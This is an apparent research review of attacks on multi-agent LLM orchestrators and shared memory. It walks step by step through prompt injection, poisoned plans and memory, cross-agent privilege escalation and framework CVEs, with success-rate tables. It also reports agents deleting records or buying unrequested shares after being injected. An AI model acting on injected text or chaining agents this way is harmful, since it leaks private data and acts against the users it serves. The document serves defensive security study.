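*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) assumes an attacker who writes the user's query and has tampered with the hidden instructions, or template, of one subagent. The query contains a trigger that looks harmless, and the template is also meant to look harmless. The attack begins only if the orchestrator sends the part of the query containing the trigger to the subagent with the tampered template.

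In their example, a user asks for flights, an account's reward balance and nearby hotels. The orchestrator splits the query into three parts and sends each to a different subagent. The part about the account contains the trigger and goes to a subagent that the attacker has tampered with. A filter that checks only the query or only the template misses half of the attack.

The researchers did not use a real orchestrator to route the parts. They used a formula for the probability that a part reaches the compromised subagent:

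```
P(compromised subagent) = α × A + ρ × A × K
```

*A* is 1 if the part concerns an account, and *K* is 1 if it contains the trigger; each is otherwise 0. The constant α is the normal tendency to send account questions to that subagent, and the routing bias ρ is the additional tendency caused by the trigger. Any result above 1 counts as 1.

They then measured how often the subagent responded to the attack. With GPT-5-mini, the results were:

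| Routing bias ρ | Trigger only | Template only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 3% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 3% | 73% |

The two pieces clearly had a much larger effect together than separately. The increase down the last column is less informative, because the formula guarantees that a larger ρ delivers the trigger more often. Arif and colleagues describe ρ as something the attacker controls, but also say that the attacker cannot modify the routing. In practice, the attacker would have to find words that influence a particular orchestrator, and the experiment doesn't show how much influence such words could have.

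The researchers also optimised where the trigger and template appeared, using three smaller models and three arrangements of agents: a central orchestrator, a chain and a branching network. This raised the average success rate across the arrangements from 23–33% to 60–65%. They say the template alone remained nearly harmless, but in their detailed results it set off the attack in 50% of runs with Mistral-7B in a chain. A company that tested this subagent by itself would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

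An attack in these experiments counted as successful if the subagent's output contained a particular marker word, which stood in for harmful behaviour. This makes successes easy to count, but it makes the tests of defences harder to interpret. With GPT-5-mini, restricting subagents to approved tools reduced the success rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each subagent only the text it needed reduced it to 58%. A model doesn't need a tool to write a word, so a restriction on tools might do considerably better against an attack that had to send money or read a private file.

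## Experiments that inject the orchestrator's prompt or corrupt its state

The harness copies saved state into later prompts, so a false record there can act as a delayed prompt injection. The orchestrator receives the text from the company's own storage, and by then the email or web page that first carried it may be gone. A coded rule can also act on a false record directly, as the payment rule did with the "approved" flag.

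Suppose the invoice company adds a file of notes on each vendor, which the orchestrator reads whenever that vendor sends an invoice. In January, a hostile invoice causes the document reader to save a note with a new bank account. That note could redirect payments in February and March, even if those invoices are genuine. Three things have to happen first:

```
P(harm) = P(the system saves the entry)
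        × P(a later prompt includes it, once saved)
        × P(the model acts on it, once included)
```

In an ordinary prompt injection, the text is already in the prompt, so only the last factor matters, but experiments on stored state have to measure all three.

### Five ways to attack a prompt

| Method | What reaches the prompt | Possible effect on the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Text that claims to replace the standing instructions | The orchestrator drops the $5,000 limit |
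| Imitation | Text laid out like a message from the harness, the user or the model itself | The orchestrator takes a vendor's sentence for a manager's answer |
| Crowding out | Very long reports | The harness cuts the payment policy to make room, or the model gives it less weight |
| Poisoned summary | A subagent's short account that keeps a false claim but drops the reasons to doubt it | The orchestrator accepts a bank account it would have questioned in the original |
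| Interference with stopping | A false statement that the work is finished, or that more remains | The system skips the ledger check, or works until the budget runs out |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a public competition that provides evidence on override and imitation, though only for single agents. Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy and worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the model to stop checking for safety problems worked in 4.1%. One template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The organisers had turned off reasoning mode for most models, so fake reasoning may work less well on models that write their own.

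Crowding out is plausible, but evidence for it is harder to find. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* that frameworks place the plan and the user's request in different positions in the prompt, which may change how much weight a model gives them. A direct test would vary the length of a subagent's report while keeping its claims the same.

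An attacker can make an agent system stop early or keep it running. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports tests of hand-written injections on browser agents. The only ones that worked were instructions to stop or claims that the task was already done. They succeeded 6% to 7% of the time, and only on older models (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o). The flight and hotel requests that Li and colleagues used kept the system running instead.

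Some systems also continue after a model refuses to proceed. Arora and colleagues found that AutoGen's Magentic-One has no instruction to halt when its planner declines to write a plan, so it calls the subagents anyway. Training may not have addressed this problem, since Zhang found no reinforcement learning method for the stopping decision in a collection of papers through May 2026.

### A database entry that leaks private records

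In an attack on an orchestrator, the injected text often has to pass through a subagent first. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one that holds employees' social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the person using the system has the right to see it, so an unprivileged attacker gains nothing by asking. The attacker uses a colleague's access instead:

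1. The attacker writes an injection into a text field in the public table, such as a department name.
2. A privileged colleague asks a routine question, and the database agent reads the field while looking for the answer.
3. The database agent follows the injection and retrieves the numbers from the private table.
4. Its report tells the orchestrator to email the numbers, perhaps as a compliance requirement, and the orchestrator passes the job on.
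5. The notification agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten injections, each in one version that used the layout of the database and one that did not. They combined these with five routine questions and three sizes of database, and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. The ranges below cover the three databases:

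| Model, used for every agent | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 success in 4 to 6 questions | 1 in 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 9 to 17 | 1 in 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 to 23 | 1 in 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 1 in 500 for the smallest database, otherwise none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none |

The attacker plants the text only once, and every question that touches it is another attempt. Naik and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of 1 in 500, a company of 100 people could leak the data within five days if each person has the necessary access and asks one such question a day. Users might notice that something was wrong, though, because GPT-4.1's accuracy on the routine questions fell from 92–100% to 62–78% with an injection in the table.

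The researchers also tested the database agent without an orchestrator. It had no way to send email, so they changed the attacker's aim to copying the private numbers into the public table. They then gave an orchestrator with only the database agent the same aim. For an attacker who didn't know the layout, the results were:

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 in 12 to 42 | 1 in 8 to 13 |
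| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 23 to 39 | 1 in 24 to 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 167 to 250 | 1 in 42 to 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 1 in 78 to 500 |

Adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 several times more vulnerable and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less so. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only when an orchestrator was present and the aim was to copy the numbers rather than email them. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is safe on its own, or against one goal, will be safe in a different system or against a different goal.

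In the mixed-model tests, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions when Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents. With the positions reversed, it never succeeded in four of the six conditions, and in the worst case it succeeded once in 84 questions. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the injection in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude received nothing that looked suspicious.

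### When a weaker model reads for a stronger one

This arrangement can save companies money because a cheap model does the reading while an expensive one makes the decisions. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested it in two programming tools, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 5 orchestrated the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol orchestrated GPT-5.6-terra in Codex.

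The task was to answer 180 questions about invented facts from a store of files. The researchers left the genuine record in place and added forgeries that contradicted it. One forgery was a correction notice. Another was a senior archivist's note saying that earlier readers had misunderstood the record. A third version combined several kinds in five documents. Each forgery contained two clues: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180:

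| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model works alone | Orchestrator delegates to the weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
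| Codex, five documents | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |

In the first three rows, delegation to an equal model did no harm, so the problem was the weaker reader, not delegation itself. The last two rows show that strong orchestrators do not always catch forgeries. Wang and Mannby report only two errors in 1,080 trials in which an orchestrator read the files itself, but that count excludes the forgeries that the orchestrators themselves missed. Delegation does the most damage when the stronger model would have caught the forgery.

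The successful forgeries contained no commands. Wang and Mannby also tried an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers, which the systems resisted in every test. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore have missed the documents that worked.

In Claude Code, the researchers could read the subagent's reports and see what the orchestrator had missed. With the five documents, Opus 5 always noticed the forgery's suspicious origin when it read the files itself, but the subagent, Haiku 4.5, mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports (22%) and after 54 of the other 84 (64%). The missing warning probably explains much of the harm, but the orchestrator also disregarded some warnings it received. For the archivist's note, the difference in error rates between reports with and without a warning was small enough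 to be chance.

Models were also more likely to accept a false report when it arrived as a subagent's tool result (85% of the time) than when identical text arrived as a message from another agent (46%). This fits the laundering that Triedman and colleagues described.

In a separate simulation, a live attacker misled one agent, which then reported to a second agent that combined results. Five models were each tested as the combining agent, and together they repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. The error was almost unavoidable because the facts were invented and the combining agent had only the false report. When the combining agents also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 trials. The invoice orchestrator is in the same position as the agents without the record, because it never sees the invoice.

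The product tests forced the orchestrator to delegate. The researchers removed its file tools in Claude Code, and in Codex they instructed it not to read the files. In normal use, an orchestrator might open a doubtful file itself. The attack failed in a code repository, where checking a claim took a single search. The failure rates therefore apply to systems where the orchestrator can't easily check the evidence or doesn't try to.

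### Central orchestrators compared with other designs

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, compared central orchestration with other designs directly. Their benchmark has 300 attack cases, in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They ran it on ten models in three AutoGen designs: Magentic-One, a fixed order and handoffs. Averaging their results over the ten models gives these success rates:

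| Attack | Central orchestrator | Fixed order | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the user's request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instruction in content the agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent that sabotages the task | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents that collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

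The central orchestrator had a clear advantage against indirect injection, but recognising the attacks doesn't explain it, since it refused in fewer than 4% of those cases. Another 69% were scored as failed attempts at the harmful task. The scoring scheme has no category for a system that ignores the injection, so some of the 69% may be harmless and others near misses. Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. In one run, an agent described a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

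The tools in this benchmark are simulated. For the two injection attacks, the attacker may add a malicious tool to the agents' set, and the attack succeeds when an agent calls it. This measures whether the agents will attempt a harmful action, but a real payment service might reject the request, and a real attacker would usually have to misuse tools the company had already installed. The models are also old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison between designs is probably more useful than the attack success rates.

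Arora and colleagues found that systems with a central orchestrator also differ greatly from one another. They used GPT-4o for the agents and drew on four existing benchmarks. In three of these, the user openly asks for something harmful, which tests misuse by the user rather than an attack by an outsider. The fourth, Agent Security Bench, adds a malicious instruction to an ordinary request:

| System | Successful attacks in Agent Security Bench |
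|---|---|
| Single agent | 82% |
| Central orchestrator, OpenAI's framework | 71% |
| Central orchestrator, LangGraph | 76% |
| Central orchestrator, Magentic-One | 93% |
| No central orchestrator, LangGraph | 84% |
| No central orchestrator, AutoGen handoff | 99% |

Two central orchestrators did better than the single agent and one did worse, so a developer learns little from knowing only that a system has a central orchestrator.

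Arora and colleagues also classified which part of each system refused. They argue that Magentic-One hides harmful goals from its subagents by giving them narrow commands, such as clicking a button. In tests on realistic websites, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's, where subagents receive larger tasks. However, most of this gap came from the planners, since LangGraph's stopped 52% of runs and Magentic-One's only 3%. In the runs that got past the planner, subagents stopped about a third in both systems. This last comparison is imperfect because the requests that got past LangGraph's planner were probably subtler, but the figures give only weak support to the idea that narrow commands explain the gap.

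### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A fixed set of injections can show that a system is vulnerable, but a score of zero shows only that those particular injections failed. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that its hand-written injections never succeeded in 140 multi-step tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and that its reproductions of well-known published techniques also failed. Developers of twelve defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but as *AutoPI* (2026) recounts, attacks on most of those defences succeeded more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them.

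The public competition used human attackers who could adapt. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do, but they had only one turn to influence the agent.

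The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models resist the attacks better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

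They built an automated attacker from 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes, compare their best attempts and revise the injection after each failure. In each of 100 scenarios, a model carries out an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the injection arrives in the result of its last tool call. The attacker's goal is a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure. With Gemini 4 Argon in all 16 attacking agents, the results were:

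| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The strength of the attacker made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario when the attacker was any of the Gemini Flash models and the defender's reasoning was hidden. A company that tested it only with one of those attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

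Kurakin and colleagues gave the injections harmless goals to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. A model might resist more strongly if the injection asked for a payment. They also turned off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and other external defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. That test used a different benchmark, so we can't tell from it how much the defences helped.

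The 34% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second a share of attempts. Competition participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario, and succeeded in 13 scenarios (35%). The two results are much closer when both are measured by scenario, but the attackers and goals were too different to rank the models.

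Both experiments tested single agents that received the injection directly. They are good evidence that an adaptive attacker could take over a subagent that reads outside content, such as the document reader. They don't show how often an injection would reach the orchestrator, because the subagent rewrites what it has read, which could remove the injection or, as in *OMNI-LEAK*, make it harder to recognise.

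### Changing a stored plan

Of the experiments on stored state, the one in *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to attacking an orchestrator. It targeted Agent-E, a web-browsing system in which a planner divides the user's task into steps and directs a second agent that operates the browser. After every step, the planner rereads the stored plan and decides what to do next.

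Their attacker can add text to the stored plan but can't change the user's request, the web pages, the standing instructions or the code. The researchers made the changes themselves. In practice, an attacker might get this access through poorly protected files on the user's computer, a cloud service that stores the agent's context, or a malicious browser extension. They tried three kinds of false step:

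- **Unrelated to the task.** A step in a recipe search tells the agent to send the user's address to a website. The planner usually rejects it because it doesn't fit the request.
- **On the same subject.** A step in a recipe search tells the agent to recommend a particular grocery app. This is often enough to insert an advertisement or a false opinion.
- **Linked by a chain of reasons.** The plan first adds a search for restaurants that serve the dish, then a look at the user's address to find the nearest one, and finally a step that sends the address to the attacker's site.

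Attacks that altered the plan succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt injections. Linking the steps raised the success rate for stealing private information by 17.7%. Tasks that asked for an opinion were the easiest to corrupt, with attacks succeeding 94.7% of the time.

The researchers had already defended against prompt injection by putting labels around outside content and a warning in the standing instructions. These defences stopped most simple injections from web pages but not the altered plans. This is probably because the harness labels a web page as untrusted but presents the plan as the planner's own work. An orchestrator's saved plan in another system could have the same weakness.

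A false step in Agent-E lasts only for the current task, because each session starts with a new plan. The experiment also begins after the attacker has gained access to the store, so it measures the last factor in the formula at the start of this section but provides little evidence about the first.

### Poisoning a memory that users share

An attacker may not need access to the storage. Some agents keep a memory bank of past requests and the reasoning used to answer them, and use similar entries as examples when a new request arrives. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison such a bank by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, requires a bank that users share.

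In their medical example, the attacker wants requests about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation that the data now sits under patient B.
2. The agent repeats this explanation in its reasoning and looks up patient B.
3. The system saves the question and the reasoning as a successful example. The attacker can help by giving positive feedback.
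4. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent fills the gap from the earlier examples, until the saved question looks entirely normal.
5. Another user asks about patient A. The system retrieves the poisoned examples because the questions are similar, and the agent follows the same reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the attacker saved malicious records in 98.2% of cases, and the attack then produced the intended reasoning in 76.8%. The malicious records remain available to later users until someone deletes them or the system stops retrieving them.

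These are single agents, and the result would not transfer to the basic invoice system, which has no memory of earlier invoices. It would become relevant if the company let the orchestrator learn from past approvals, because a vendor could then submit several small invoices to establish a false pattern before sending a large one. This would be harder for the vendor than for Dong and colleagues' attacker, who can read the agent's answers and adjust the next question.

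### How long poisoned entries last

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) follows poisoned memory entries across several sessions in two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In every type of attack tested, some instructions saved in one session influenced a later session without any further action by the attacker. HERMES was considerably more vulnerable. It has looser rules about what to save, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Saving and retrieving more freely helps an agent with long tasks, so developers may have to give up some usefulness to reduce this risk.

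*MemoryDojo* (2026) extends the comparison to five memory systems and 155 sequences of sessions in four fields. It reports large differences in how often poisoning succeeded, so a single success rate for memory poisoning would not be meaningful. Checking entries before saving them may not be enough to prevent poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that includes entries that stay dormant until a certain context arises, reports that such checks were much less effective against attacks more complicated than a directly corrupted entry.

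The system can also write the harmful entry itself in response to a real attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that learns a new rule whenever it observes a harmful action. The attacker carries out an attack to make the defence save a bad rule, which may keep blocking the original attack but also make the system unavailable for legitimate work. In STRIDE terms, this is tampering with the state that causes a lasting denial of service.

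When several agents share one memory, an attacker has more ways to write to it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes a hostile agent that writes false entries, an honest agent that saves false content from outside, and an agent that behaves well for a long time before writing false entries. The same three kinds of agent could corrupt an orchestrator's shared state, although the third needs a record that lasts across many tasks.

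### How far the memory results apply to orchestrators

Unlike long-term memory, an orchestrator's task state is often discarded when the task ends, which limits how long a false entry can last. During the task, however, the harness may put the whole history into every prompt. The attacker then doesn't need to make an entry resemble a future question, because the second factor in the formula is already close to 1. Results from single agents support the claim that models act on false stored text, but the success rates don't apply directly to an orchestrator.

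In February 2026, Naik and colleagues described academic research on orchestrator security as sparse. That is less true now for attacks on routing and on subagents' reports, which researchers have since tested in several benchmarks and in commercial products, but research on stored state is still sparse. A more direct experiment would place one false entry in an orchestrator's saved state, let the system continue with ordinary work, and count how many later routing decisions and tool calls the entry changed.

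## Vulnerability reports and incidents in deployed orchestration software

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on the routing, state and prompts of several products that companies already use. Some attacks exploited ordinary programming errors, which the vendors patched. In others, the software worked as designed but trusted text that an outsider could write, and the vendors responded with advice about settings or a warning in their documentation.

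### Saved state that runs as code in LangGraph

LangGraph saves its state after each step using components called checkpointers. A checkpointer turns the program's objects into bytes, then rebuilds them when the run resumes. Rebuilding an object can involve calling a function, so if the loader rebuilds whatever the saved bytes describe, an attacker who controls those bytes may be able to run commands on the server (remote code execution, or RCE).

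LangGraph had this weakness in two storage formats. OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer*, a copy of LangChain's advisory from November 2025, describes the weakness in JSON, a text format. LangGraph normally saved state in msgpack, a binary format. If the state contained an invalid character that msgpack couldn't encode, older versions switched to JSON, and the JSON loader would call any function named in the saved data. In LangChain's demonstration, the first request saved hostile data along with such a character, and the second loaded the data and ran the attacker's command.

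The attack works only if the application saves untrusted data in its state. The invoice system could do this if the document reader returned a structured record copied from a vendor's attachment and the harness saved the whole record. LangChain's fix limits the loader to a list of approved object types.

Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined the msgpack version of the weakness with a flaw in how LangGraph searches its saved states. The attack needs an application that lets users search the history with filters of their own, such as "user_id: alice":

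1. The attacker sends a filter whose name, the "user_id" part, contains a database command. LangGraph handled the values in filters safely but pasted the names straight into its query.
2. The command adds an invented row to the search results. This row has never been in the database.
3. LangGraph treats the row as a saved state and loads it.
4. The msgpack loader follows the instructions in the row and runs the attacker's program on the server.

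No language model takes part in this attack. The first step is ordinary SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent.

Each flaw has a CVE number, a public identifier, and a severity score out of 10. The scores below come from OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), OSV's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) and, for the last two, The Hacker News (2026):

| Flaw | Location | Severity | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
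| CVE-2025-64439 | JSON loader | 7.4 | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | Search in the SQLite checkpointer | 7.3 | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | msgpack loader | 6.8 | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Search in the Redis checkpointer | 6.5 | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |

The separate scores understate what an attacker could do with the second and third flaws together. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), the msgpack flaw matters only after an earlier break-in that lets the attacker change the saved states. Porat's attacker doesn't need that access, because the invented row exists only in the search results. The score for the search flaw is also based on an attacker with local access to the machine, but Porat's attacker only has to send a request to the application.

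Public records conflict on some of the fixes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* reads "No known patch is public", but GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* (2026) lists version 1.0.10 as fixed, so a company that checked only MITRE's record could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to install. For the Redis flaw, The Hacker News gives 1.0.1 as the first safe version and Porat gives 1.0.2, so 1.0.2 is the safer choice.

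Porat reported the two search flaws and the msgpack flaw to LangChain on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite search three weeks later, which broke the attack chain, and fixed the msgpack loader in early March. Other researchers had found both flaws independently, so attackers could probably have found them too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025) records SQL injection in a neighbouring part of LangGraph in October 2025. The same kind of mistake appeared in three components within four months, and patching one did not fix the others.

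LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but far fewer systems were exposed. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. Porat's chain affects only companies that host LangGraph themselves, use the SQLite checkpointer and let users write their own filters. A vendor who can only email invoices could not send such a filter.

Check Point, the security company that published Porat's research, argues that old kinds of flaw become more dangerous inside agent frameworks because the frameworks have so much access. This is true of a server that holds the payment agent's credentials, but whether it is true elsewhere depends on what each company has connected to its framework.

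### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work even when no developer has placed them in the same workflow. A component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent for each task.

Aaron Costello, who led security research at AppOmni, showed in 2025 how an employee with few privileges could exploit this. The employee could create tickets but could not read other people's. Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. The attack then ran as follows:

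1. The employee writes an instruction in the description of a new ticket. It tells any agent reading the ticket to copy the contents of another ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it needs help.
2. The administrator asks the first agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The first agent can't change records, so the system brings in the second.
4. The second agent works with the administrator's privileges. It opens the private ticket and copies its contents into the employee's ticket, where the employee can read them.

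In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attack depended on three defaults: the standard models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was discoverable. It also required tools that could act without a person's approval. AppOmni advises customers to require approval for powerful tools and to separate powerful agents from harmless ones by team.

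ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello did not dispute this, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, but ServiceNow's confirmation leaves little doubt that the path existed.

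### A comment that starts a privileged agent at Google

Google used AI agents to help manage the public repository for the Python code of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how an outsider could use one of these agents to control another.

One agent processed every problem report and proposed change from the public. The other had wider permissions and was meant to start only when a trusted project member posted a command in a comment. However, the first agent posted its comments with a project member's credentials, so the rule that started the second agent accepted those comments as a member's commands.

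*«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent") (Antipov, 2026) describes the steps of the attack. The attacker first proposes a change that combines a real improvement with malicious code. A second proposal contains a prompt injection that makes the public agent post the command that starts the privileged agent. The privileged agent then carries out the attacker's instruction. The discussion page looks as though a person had asked for a review and Google's Gemini model had approved the code.

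In STRIDE terms, the public agent's comment spoofs a member, the false review history creates a repudiation problem, and the attacker gains the second agent's privileges. The rule was ordinary code, like the invoice system's payment rule, and had a similar flaw. It checked which account had posted the comment but had no record of who wrote the text.

This flaw let an attacker make an agent post comments, and it was serious only because another part of the system treated comments as commands. Lisichkin recalls in *I'll just call you*, an abstract for the DEF CON security conference, that at first an attacker seemed able to do little more than trigger comments, so the flaw would have been easy to dismiss. An analyst who examined each agent separately could miss the connection.

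The researchers showed that an attacker could steal a credential that allowed changes to proposals. But Google's agents couldn't add code to the project by themselves, so the attacker would still have had to persuade a maintainer to accept the malicious change. Google refused to pay a reward because its rules exclude attacks that rely on deceiving a person. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) reports that Google did credit the researcher and deleted the vulnerable workflows. Giving the public agent its own account would have prevented most of the attack.

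### Session smuggling between companies' agents

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a hostile subagent could do during an ordinary conversation. A financial assistant served the user and delegated research to the attacker's agent through A2A, the protocol that defines the agent cards described earlier.

A2A lets the second agent send further messages before it answers. In the first test, the user wanted news about the AI market. The research agent asked a series of apparently harmless questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second test, the research agent already had information about the tool for buying shares, and it got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not requested. Both times, the research agent also returned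 the expected news, which is all an ordinary chat window would have shown the user.

Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. Unlike a hostile document, whose text is fixed, a hostile agent can read each reply and change its approach. In this case, the attacker's questions reached the orchestrator's prompt as messages from a partner in an agreed task. A signed agent card would not stop a hostile partner from doing this.

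The researchers found no flaw in A2A itself, so its developers had nothing to patch. They expect the same problem with any protocol that keeps conversation history, though they consider the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. The invoice company would lose that advantage if it rented its ledger agent from a supplier.

Unit 42 built both agents for the test. The result shows that A2A allows this attack, but a commercial financial assistant might have refused to buy the shares or asked the user first.

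### Reaching a chosen agent in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service on which companies can build multi-agent systems. Its orchestrator, called the supervisor, can handle every request, or a company can add a router that sends simple requests straight to a subagent and complicated ones to the supervisor.

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack by a user with normal access to a Bedrock chatbot. Unit 42 attacked Amazon's own sample application, which manages household energy with a supervisor and three subagents. The attack had four stages:

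1. **Detect the routing.** The router's and supervisor's standing instructions contain different labels and tools. The attacker writes a request that gets a different answer depending on which of them receives it.
2. **Find the subagents.** The supervisor has instructions not to name its subagents. The attacker asks instead for a general description of the help available, and infers the subagents from the answer.
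3. **Reach one of them.** If there is a router, the attacker phrases the request to match the chosen subagent's subject. Otherwise, the attacker asks the supervisor to forward a message word for word.
4. **Use it.** The message asks the subagent to describe its instructions or tools, or to use a tool with the attacker's text.

The subagents disclosed their working rules and the inputs their tools accept. The solar panel agent also opened a support ticket that asked for a refund and free credits for the attacker. A company might refuse that request, so the possible loss depends on who or what processes the tickets.

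The router added a weakness because the attacker could influence whether the supervisor took part. A request that looked simple went directly to a subagent, so it would have bypassed any check that only the supervisor performed.

Unit 42 had turned off two protections, Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks and a step that screens requests before the agents receive them. With the guardrail on, all the attacks failed. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon's security team confirmed that the protections work when a company configures them properly. The failed attacks are good evidence for turning the guardrail on, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because Unit 42 had designed them for a system without it.

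### Default permissions in Amazon's AgentCore toolkit

Another Unit 42 report examined a toolkit for deploying agents on AgentCore, a related Amazon service. The toolkit could automatically create permissions for each new agent. These permissions covered every agent in the company's account, so an attacker who took over one agent could reach the others.

An agent needed only a long identifier to read another agent's memory. The default permissions also let an agent download any other agent's packaged files, and Unit 42 found the identifier in one of those files. With it, an attacker could read the other agent's stored conversations or add false entries to them. An attacker may not need such permissions to corrupt a memory, since Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates that indirect prompt injection can plant instructions in a Bedrock agent's long-term memory.

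The default permissions also let any agent start any other. If the invoice company had used them, an attacker who controlled the document reader could have called the payment agent directly, bypassing the orchestrator and its payment rule. Only a check inside the payment tool could then have stopped the payment.

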